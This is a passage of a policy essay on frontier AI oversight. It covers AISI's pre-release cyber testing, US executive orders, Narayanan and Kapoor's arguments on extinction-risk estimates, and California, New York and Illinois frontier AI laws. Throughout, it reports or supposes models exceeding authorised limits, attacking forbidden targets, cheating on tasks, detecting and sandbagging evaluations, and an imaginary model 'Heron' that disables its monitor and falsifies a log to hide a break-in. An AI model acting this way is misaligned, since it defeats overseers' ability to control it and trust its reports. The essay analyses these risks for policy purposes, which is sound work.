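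This is better evidence of a control problem than a high score on a hacking range, because the model was doing something its instructions excluded. But the 29.2 per cent rate comes from one kind of exercise with the blocking classifiers off, so it doesn't measure how often Astra would attack someone in ordinary use. AISI named as the main limitation that Astra may have detected that its surroundings were simulated. A model might act more recklessly than usual if it detects that it is in a simulation. AISI still thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, partly because of earlier incidents, including 19 unsanctioned actions by other models during AISI's own tests with live internet access (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

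Astra went on sale despite AISI's findings. OpenAI later cancelled a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own internal tests showed that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

### Why a clean result proves little

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the company Northgate that once switched off its own monitor, tampers with its monitor in one run out of every 200. If AISI tested Heron 100 times, it would have a 61 per cent chance of missing the behaviour. If Northgate's customers ran Heron a million times a week, Heron would tamper with its monitor about 5,000 times each week. Testers can improve their odds by choosing situations likely to provoke the behaviour, but they have to guess what those situations are. AISI based its Astra test on incidents that had already happened, and it acknowledged that finding new kinds of failure remained "an urgent and open technical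 question".

Limited time makes this worse. Executive Order 14409 offers federal testers a head start of up to 30 days, but AISI needed five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy. If testers discover on the fifth day that a model has an unfamiliar ability, they will have to study it with tests they already have. AISI has written software that stops repeating a test once the estimate is stable, and another tool that helps people follow long records of a model's work. These save time, but people still have to interpret the records.

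Models can also spoil a test. In April 2026 AISI placed an AI agent inside a sealed environment on its research platform and took steps to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name and worked out the identity of one of its human operators. A model that can do this might behave well only during tests, as Cohen, Kolt and colleagues feared, or it might "sandbag", deliberately doing worse than it could so that testers underestimate it. OpenAI acknowledged in the Astra system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the evidence that models notice evaluations.

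Cheating can also inflate a score. AISI found that every model it tested on cyber tasks sometimes tried a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). If a model finds the answer by breaking the rules, its score overstates the skill the task was meant to measure. The cheating may also reveal a different skill that testers had not thought to look for, but they can only find out by reviewing what the model did.

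Another problem is what researchers call saturation. When models complete nearly every task in a set, the set no longer shows which model is stronger or how fast models are improving. By May 2026 Mythos Preview was solving all six of AISI's longest short-suite tasks on every attempt. Without the cap on tokens, success rates were too high for AISI to calculate a time horizon. Zero Energy "was solved the first time we used it", AISI said in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", so officials know only the minimum that the two models can do.

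Testing before release can also come too late for dangers that arise during internal use, as Heron's tampering did. The AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. If the danger is that a model will help build an uncontrollable successor, the months of internal use may matter more than the release date. AISI has begun to examine the monitors that companies use on their own models, which it can do only with a company's permission. This addresses the danger more directly than another test just before release.

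Testing has its own dangers. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after its incident and resumed most of its work around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

### From capability to harm

Even a perfect measure of a dangerous ability would not give the probability that someone will be hurt, because an attacker also has to obtain the model, defeat its safeguards, get into a real network and avoid the people defending it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the Zero Energy results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any well-protected organisation, or show that a model could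 evade a capable security team. He added that many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

Some sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and that its launch brought no catastrophe, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*. The lack of a catastrophe is a fair reason to doubt predictions of immediate disaster. It is weaker evidence about the models' abilities, because GPT-5.5 was released with safeguards that AISI's testers did not face, and attackers need time to learn to use a new tool.

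The cost of a successful attack helps connect a model's ability to the harm it could do. Suppose a model always succeeds once it is inside a network, but only one attempt in 20 gets inside, and only one in ten of those escapes notice. One attempt in 200 then succeeds. If each attempt cost $168, like a median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, a successful attack would cost about $34,000. The two probabilities are invented, and no institute has published reliable ones. Until somebody measures them, a score from a cyber range is a poor basis for forecasting damage, though it is a good reason to strengthen defences.

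The tests provide even less evidence about whether a model could cause human extinction. A model that takes over a simulated company has shown one of several abilities it would need to escape human control, and no test yet measures whether people would fail to stop it.

### Trust and the power to compel

Institutes can test only the models they receive, and in September 2026 Anthropic did not give AISI Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was available only to a set of American organisations. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had examined them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A US official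 said Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described Anthropic's decision as part of a pattern and said it was the second time in a month that the company had declined.

AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that its "trusted relationships" still let it test models that represented jumps in capability across the industry, such as GPT-6 Astra. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He did not list them all.

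De Zoete's reply has a sensible argument behind it. A law can oblige a company to hand over a model, but good testing also needs the company's engineers to explain how the model works, supply an early checkpoint and switch off the filters. A company that sees the testers as investigators may give them the legal minimum and have a lawyer approve every answer. AISI has kept to this voluntary approach, writing in October that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Relying on companies' goodwill might tempt it to soften bad news, but its frank report on Astra is evidence that it has not always done so.

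AISI relies on trust and still cannot demand a model or delay a release. Proposals to give it legal powers gained support that autumn, but those powers would solve only part of September's problem, because Anthropic's refusal followed a request from its own government. Parliament could forbid the sale in Britain of any model that AISI had not examined, which would give companies that wanted British customers a strong reason to cooperate. But Parliament could not easily obtain a model that stayed in the United States. Narayan acknowledged this dependence when he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

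## 2024 and 2025: the dispute over uncertain risk estimates and Washington's retreat

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required the developers of the largest AI models to report on them to the US government. Neither testing institute had the power to require such reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Meanwhile, two computer scientists at Princeton argued that governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk. Like the Trump administration, they opposed restrictions on AI development, but the scientists' argument gives little support to the revocation.

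### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed his executive order on AI two days before the Bletchley summit opened. No law required developers to tell the government about their models, so he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives presidents powers to ensure national defence.

Section 4.2 of the order required the Secretary of Commerce to demand reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" (Federal Register, 2023). The definition, reproduced in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), covered large general-purpose models that could perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, even if the developer had added safeguards. One of its three examples was a model that permitted "the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception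 or obfuscation". This brought loss of control into federal policy, although the order's statement of purpose mentioned fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and national security but not extinction.

Until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, it began at 10^23, a thousand times lower. Developers had to tell the government about:

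- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of help with biological weapons, hacking and self-replication, and what they had done in response.

Owners of computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and computing power if its theoretical capacity was at least 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 320,000 of the A100 chips that Heim and Koessler used in their calculation. At full speed, a cluster at that threshold would pass 10^26 operations in about twelve days. A cluster a tenth of the size would need nearly four months and would not have to be reported, but the developer would still have to report the model. The order also told the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign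 customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks.

The order would have covered Northgate's model Heron, which took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. The government would have learned of Heron while Northgate was still planning to train it, much earlier than under a law that requires a report at release. But Northgate might not have had to report the false line in the log, because Heron tampered with its monitor during ordinary coding work rather than in a red-team test. Section 4.2 also gave officials no power to block Heron's release, whatever the reports contained.

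Because these duties did not need a vote in Congress, Biden could impose them quickly and Trump could remove them just as quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, Trump did so through Executive Order 14148, which rescinded a series of Biden's orders. Some tasks in Trump's own Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, resemble tasks in the Biden order he had revoked.

### Paris, Washington and New Delhi

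Three weeks after the revocation, Vice President JD Vance addressed the AI Action Summit in Paris, which followed the summits at Bletchley and Seoul. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off" and that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing about safety". He declined to sign the summit's final statement, Deseret News (2025) reported, citing Reuters. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) described a widening three-way rift over the technology's future. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a significant departure from earlier summits, whose tone it considered "pessimistic and foreboding".

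Vance objected to the burden of rules and questioned the motives of those who wanted them. He said that when a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulations, governments should consider whether the public or the incumbent would benefit. He gave no reason to think a catastrophe unlikely. He also promised to keep adversaries from "attaining AI capabilities that threaten all of our people", so he evidently believed some AI capabilities were dangerous, at least in adversaries' hands.

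The administration turned this outlook into policy in July 2025 with an action plan for AI. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the plan criticized Biden's order for having "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". It told federal agencies to limit some AI funding for states whose rules might make the money less effective, but promised not to interfere with "prudent" state laws. It encouraged developers to publish their model weights but left the decision to them.

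Yet the plan also acknowledged that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes its behaviour hard to predict where lives are at stake. It supported better evaluations and proposed that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a research programme on interpreting and controlling AI systems. The administration was withdrawing more from imposing duties on developers than from studying risk, and the federal testing institute survived under its new name.

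India hosted the next summit, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. Its title again left out the word "safety", which the Bletchley summit had used. The International AI Safety Report 2026, chaired by Yoshua Bengio and published shortly before the summit, recorded that experts still disagreed widely about how likely loss of control was.

### Why extinction estimates are hard to check

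Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think such disagreement is a reason to keep the estimates out of policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they consider how a forecaster might persuade a sceptic to accept a probability, and argue that every approach fails for human extinction from AI.

Most estimates of risk come from counting similar past events, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer can predict how often a driver will crash from the records of many similar drivers. Existential risk from AI has no such record. Forecasters have turned to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

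A good theory can sometimes substitute for a record of past events. No asteroid has ended civilisation, but astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts, know how much rarer larger ones are, and can calculate roughly how large an impact would wreck the world's agriculture. AI risk depends on inventions and political decisions, for which nobody has a comparable model.

The remaining estimates rest on personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with training and a good record in prediction, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 per cent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 per cent or less.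 If they had to trust either group, Narayanan and Kapoor would choose the superforecasters, because specialists have tended to predict worse than trained forecasters. But they suspect that even the lower figure is far too high.

They also doubt that a good forecasting record would help. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, one of whom always reports it while the other never goes below 1 per cent and so overstates every smaller risk. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only about one question in a hundred, and only slightly. Under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome, it would take about a trillion questions to be 95 per cent confident that the better forecaster would score better. Under the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it would take about a hundred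 million. However, a forecaster who calls an event impossible receives an infinite logarithmic penalty if it happens, which gives anyone who is unsure a reason to guess high.

Those enormous numbers depend on the mix of questions. If the second forecaster gave 1 per cent to each of 1,000 independent events and none happened, people would distrust her, because that would occur only about once in 23,000 times if 1 per cent were correct. Asking only about rare events can therefore expose a forecaster who exaggerates. The obstacle is the one Narayanan and Kapoor began with, since nobody can find 1,000 events similar enough to AI extinction for the results to matter.

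Their argument shows that the estimates are weak, not that the risk is small. A reader made this point in a comment on the essay, asking how they could be confident that restrictions on AI development were "likely to increase x-risk" when they thought the risk too uncertain to estimate. The essay lists reasons forecasters might guess too high, including that people who worry about AI are more likely to study it. It deliberately leaves aside reasons they might guess too low, on the ground that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers. Price, the Cambridge philosopher, put the burden of proof on the other side, and uncertainty alone cannot settle who should bear it.

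Narayanan and Kapoor defend their choice with the principle that, in a liberal democracy, the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. This has some force against a ban on open models, which would impose large losses on their publishers because of a disputed forecast. But reasonable people could also refuse to let a few companies expose them to a risk of death because of an equally controversial belief that the risk is negligible. The principle is therefore more useful for requiring both sides to justify their positions than for presuming against rules.

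### When a rule is worth its cost

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the rule. Suppose a licensing system for frontier models would cost the world $50 billion a year in delayed products, staff and paperwork, or $3.75 trillion from 2026 through 2100. Suppose also that extinction would kill eight billion people. If the probability of extinction is 3 per cent and licensing removes a hundredth of that risk, the system saves 2.4 million lives on average. Each costs about $1.6 million, which is below the $10 million we assume governments will pay to save a life. The table gives the cost per life under other assumptions. The probabilities come from the tournament, and the other figures are invented.

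| Share of the risk that licensing removes | Superforecasters' median (0.38%) | AI experts' median (3%) | AI experts' upper quartile (12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | $1.2 million | $160,000 | $39,000 |
| One hundredth | $12 million | $1.6 million | $390,000 |
| One thousandth | $123 million | $16 million | $3.9 million |

If licensing removes a tenth of the risk, it is worth the money on all three estimates. If it removes a hundredth, it is worth the money on both of the experts' estimates but narrowly not on the superforecasters'. If it removes only a thousandth, it is worth the money only on the highest estimate. The two medians differ by a factor of eight, while the assumed effects of licensing differ by a factor of a hundred, and there is no tournament or experiment to narrow that wider range. People argue far more about the probability of extinction than about how much a particular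 licence would reduce it, although the size of the reduction matters at least as much.

Licensing could even increase the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions would concentrate AI in a few companies and leave society dependent on a single line of defence. If licensing raised the probability of extinction by a hundredth, from 3 to 3.03 per cent, expected deaths would rise by 2.4 million. A higher initial estimate would strengthen the case against licensing. Anyone who cites a high probability of extinction to support a rule therefore also needs evidence that the rule works.

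A second reader of the essay pointed out that nobody knows what the forecasts assume about precautions. The natural risk of an asteroid impact is easy to separate from the effect of people's efforts to prevent it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already work on controlling their models as part of making a usable product. If a forecaster puts the risk at 0.38 per cent because she expects governments to regulate, a government that uses her figure to reject regulation has misread it.

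The calculation also leaves out future generations. If extinction prevented a trillion people from being born, and they counted as much as people alive now, every cost in the table would fall by a factor of more than a hundred and licensing would pass in every cell. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however small the chance that he exists. The comparison is fair when the imagined population is so large that no realistic cost or probability could change the answer, because the calculation can't then help anyone choose between policies. It is much less fair when the estimate is 3 per cent and only people already alive are counted.

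Disclosure is much easier to justify. If reports and basic testing cost $100 million a year, the total to 2100 would be $7.5 billion. On the superforecasters' median, removing a thousandth of the risk would then cost about $250,000 per life, and removing only a ten-thousandth would cost $2.5 million per life. Disclosure could still fail this test if the true risk were hundreds of times smaller, but it also helps with lesser disasters, which are not included in the calculation. Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar position without this calculation. They recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible.

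### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor set out the view of AI behind these recommendations in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. New AI methods may arrive suddenly, but businesses need time to turn them into products and reorganise their work to use them. Factories took nearly 40 years to become much more productive with electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In dangerous fields, caution slows adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people to have time to notice failures and to remain in control, with more and more of them employed to supervise AI.

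Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They use the word in an unusual sense, to mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the question. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements resolved the uncertainty. Research on AI might do the same, which is a good argument for funding it. But unlike the asteroid, AI systems are becoming more capable while researchers study the risk, and companies earn money by advancing them.

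They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and recover from them. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open models. They would counter fraudulent AI-written emails by improving email filters and browsers, because a model asked for a persuasive message cannot distinguish marketing from fraud. They would counter bioterrorism by restricting dangerous materials and screening orders for synthetic DNA. These defences work whichever model the attacker uses, whereas a licensing system fails once someone steals or copies a model.

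Many of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose would help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. These include transparency requirements, incident reports, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government. Executive Order 14110's reporting duties were largely of this kind, so the essay's argument is a poor justification for revoking them. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge more openly than many advocates where the two outlooks conflict. Encouraging open models spreads defensive tools and limits the power of large companies, but they accept that it might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would promote such models cautiously and be ready to change course.

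Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had accepted their account of AI's slow effect on jobs but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary measures. They argued that a measure becomes more extraordinary, and needs stronger justification, if it restricts people before any demonstrated harm, burdens toolmakers rather than wrongdoers, or bypasses the legislature. Executive Order 14110 bypassed Congress, but it mostly sought information.

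Their example of overreaction is encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and proposed guaranteeing itself a way to read private messages. Court rulings and executive branch decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The episode is a warning that regulation can do harm officials fail to foresee, though an encryption program could not pursue a goal of its own.

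The capabilities AI models showed in 2026 challenge the essay more than any rival forecast does. By December two models had solved AISI's Zero Energy test, which the institute had expected to remain unsolved all year. Businesses may still adopt technology slowly, as the essay claims, but Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption", and that their case on misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They point out that security teams have long used automated tools to find flaws faster than any unaided person could. Yet they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and they criticize the federal government for doing little to prepare them. If governments neglect resilience, the case for holding back a dangerous model while defenders catch up becomes stronger.

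The record on misalignment is mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in their 2025 essay that a system that ignored obvious limits would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that its developer would shut it down and redesign it. OpenAI did cancel GPT-6.1 Astra when it exceeded its authorised limits. But GPT-6 Astra went on sale even though AISI had seen it attack forbidden targets in simulations, and the incidents of summer 2026 involved agents that caused trouble before release. Narayanan and Kapoor had also expected the risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development, and that part of their account now looks weak.

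*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes the reasoning behind the comparison with electricity. It mainly objects that a technology can have gradual effects at first and still be unlike earlier technologies. It nevertheless accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, on the grounds that the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

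### The race with China

The same concern drove the Action Plan. Its introduction, reproduced in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), said the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. The argument is that if American rules slow American companies while Chinese companies continue, the world will get the same dangerous systems a little later, under a government that Americans trust less. In Paris, Vance similarly warned other countries against tying themselves to "an authoritarian master".

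Narayanan and Kapoor answer part of this argument by distinguishing nuclear weapons from nuclear power. Countries raced to build weapons, but there was no similar race to build power stations, because a careless country bears most of the harm from its own accidents. They therefore see no obvious reason for countries to compete by lowering safety standards for ordinary uses of AI. They also doubt that rivalry has prevented regulation, since American state legislatures considered about 700 AI bills in 2024 alone. But they deliberately exclude military AI and cyberattacks, which are much of what worries Washington. Their argument is also weaker for an uncontrolled system that could spread across borders, since the country that built it would not bear most of the harm.

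The strength of the objection depends on how long a rule delays companies. Suppose American companies are six months ahead of their Chinese rivals. A nine-month licensing process would use up the whole lead, but a 30-day government test would use at most a sixth of it, and less if the company ran its own final checks at the same time. A report that an engineer writes while training continues would cause almost no delay. Vance's and the Action Plan's warnings about competition are therefore much stronger arguments against a long licensing process or a pause than against the duties in Executive Order 14110.

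Some rules even help a country stay ahead. A foreign government that steals the weights of a leading model gets a system that might otherwise have taken it months and billions of dollars to develop. Biden's order made developers report how they protected their weights and sought to reveal when foreign customers were training large models on American computers. Trump's administration shared these aims. Vance promised to protect American AI from theft, and the Action Plan directed intelligence agencies to collect information on foreign frontier projects.

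A country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control, so the prospect of China building one is no reason for the United States to do so. But if China would build it anyway, an American halt would not remove the danger. The objection is right on this point, so the United States needs some agreement with China and a way for each country to check that the other is complying.

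## 2024 to 2026: American state laws on catastrophic risk

California was considering its own rules for AI developers while the federal government was dropping its reporting requirements for the same companies. In 2024 the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and in 2025 he signed SB 53, which mainly requires developers to explain how they manage such risks. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the Illinois law also requires audits.

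### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, developers would have had to determine whether a model could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure, keep a way to shut it down, and hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have had to write a safety plan before training began. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, operators of large computer clusters would also have had to identify their customers and be able to cut off anyone training an advanced model.

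The ban on releasing dangerous models was the bill's strongest provision. Under it, Northgate, the imaginary developer whose model Heron switched off its own monitor, could not have just described the problem and put Heron on sale. If Heron had later hurt people, the attorney general could have argued in court that the risk had been unreasonable from the start. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) lists this new liability, the shutdown duty and the checks on cloud customers among the features that critics attacked. The critics had a point about uncertainty, because a company might not learn how much risk was reasonable until a judge decided.

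Eight of California's members of Congress joined OpenAI, Google and Meta in opposing the bill, and told Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical". Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message he argued that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used for critical decisions or in risky settings, and that it applied strict standards even to basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry.

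Newsom had objected to the bill's focus on large models, but a year later he signed a law with the same compute threshold. His demand for evidence had a more lasting effect.

### An expert report and a narrower bill

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the report's near-term priorities are transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The experts called their approach "trust but verify". They argued that companies should design their own safeguards because they know most about their models, but that they should also disclose the evidence and let others check it.

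A legislature that acts early may entrench bad rules, but if it waits, people may get hurt. Disclosure addresses this problem by giving legislators evidence for better rules later, though it helps less with a disaster that nobody can reverse.

In July 2025 Wiener expanded an existing bill, SB 53, to carry out the recommendations, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. One draft required independent audits from 2030, a date the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee chose to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The legislature then dropped the audits, which left the law relying much more on trust than on verification. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, according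 to the committee's later analysis. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by technology companies.

### What SB 53 requires

According to the text in AGORA, SB 53 counts all the computing power that goes into a model, including fine-tuning and other later changes, so a developer cannot stay below 10^26 operations by training in stages. The revenue threshold applies to the previous calendar year and includes the revenue of affiliated companies. A laboratory with a high-revenue parent company may therefore count as a large developer from the start, while an independent start-up that first earns $500 million in 2026 becomes one in 2027.

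Smaller developers above the compute threshold have lighter duties. They must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical safety incidents. They must not make false statements about catastrophic risk. But the Act's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so a company with revenue of $400 million that hid an incident would break the law without facing the Act's fine.

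The definition of catastrophic risk sets thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage. It excludes risks from information that people could find elsewhere in substantially similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The exception for public information is sensible when a model repeats a textbook, but it is harder to apply when a model combines facts from 200 papers into a usable plan for a weapon.

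California's law requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the use of outside assessors, security for unreleased model weights, and the risk that a model used internally will get around oversight. The developer sets its own thresholds, but any breach of its framework violates the law. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into public accountability.

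That is a real advance on the promises companies made in Seoul, but it leaves a large gap because a developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. If Northgate's framework says it will shelve a model that helps amateurs make viruses, Northgate must do so only until it changes the framework. SB 53 would not prevent a company from dropping a pledge to pause development, as Anthropic did in 2026.

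Employees may also act as a check on developers. SB 53 gives special protection to staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may take concerns about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also let them complain anonymously and must update them monthly on the investigation. If a protected employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

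The whistleblower protections cover only some employees. The Northgate engineer who noticed Heron's false log entry might not qualify if her job was to write billing software. California's general labour law could still protect her for reporting a legal violation, but might not protect her for reporting something dangerous that was lawful. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility.

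### What New York and Illinois add

New York's RAISE Act was originally closer to SB 1047. The law firm Willkie (2025) reported that the legislature's version would have barred developers from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after industry pressure had weakened it, according to Andrews in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. She signed a final amendment on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of what they had been, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

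The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, still goes beyond California's SB 53 in some ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, instead of California's 15 days. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and require further disclosures. This office may be the Act's most useful addition, because it can correct some gaps without waiting for the legislature.

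New York also forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The Act specifies that the statement include ownership, addresses and contacts. The requirement resembles a licence, but the Act does not make a model's safety a condition of filing. A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day. By comparison, Northgate's revenue is about $5.5 million a day, or $2 billion a year.

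Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Its definitions and thresholds closely track those in the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual audit by an independent third party, starting in 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls this the first such mandate for large AI developers in the United States. According to the government technology supplier Carahsoft, the auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

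The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to securities law, which requires a company to describe its business accurately but not to run it well. Likewise, an Illinois auditor checks whether Northgate follows its framework, even if the framework is weak.

Auditors also work for the companies they judge, a conflict of interest that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan raised in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Two California laws from September 2026 address it. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Governor Newsom then asked another group of experts whether the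 state should require frontier developers to have verification organisations in their laboratories. The standards should help, but a company will still have some influence over its auditor if it can hire a more lenient one the next year.

The main differences between the three frontier laws are these:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
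| Revenue of a large developer | Over $500 million | Over $500 million | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
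| Independent audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Registration with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### One incident under three laws

Suppose Northgate sells Heron in all three states. In early 2027, during ordinary coding work, Heron switches off its monitor, writes a false line in the log and breaks into a payroll company's network. It does $40 million of damage but hurts nobody. Northgate finds the break-in on Monday 1 March. At noon on Thursday 4 March, an engineer establishes that Heron falsified the log to hide what it was doing.

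The break-in alone is not a critical safety incident under the definition the laws share. It caused no death or injury, and $40 million is 4 per cent of the property damage that would make it a catastrophe. Northgate may have to report it only because Heron deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and only if the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Northgate would be wise to conclude that the episode did show this, because a model that hides an attack on a payroll company might hide one on a power grid. If Heron had broken in without touching the monitor or the log, Northgate would probably not have to report to any of the three states.

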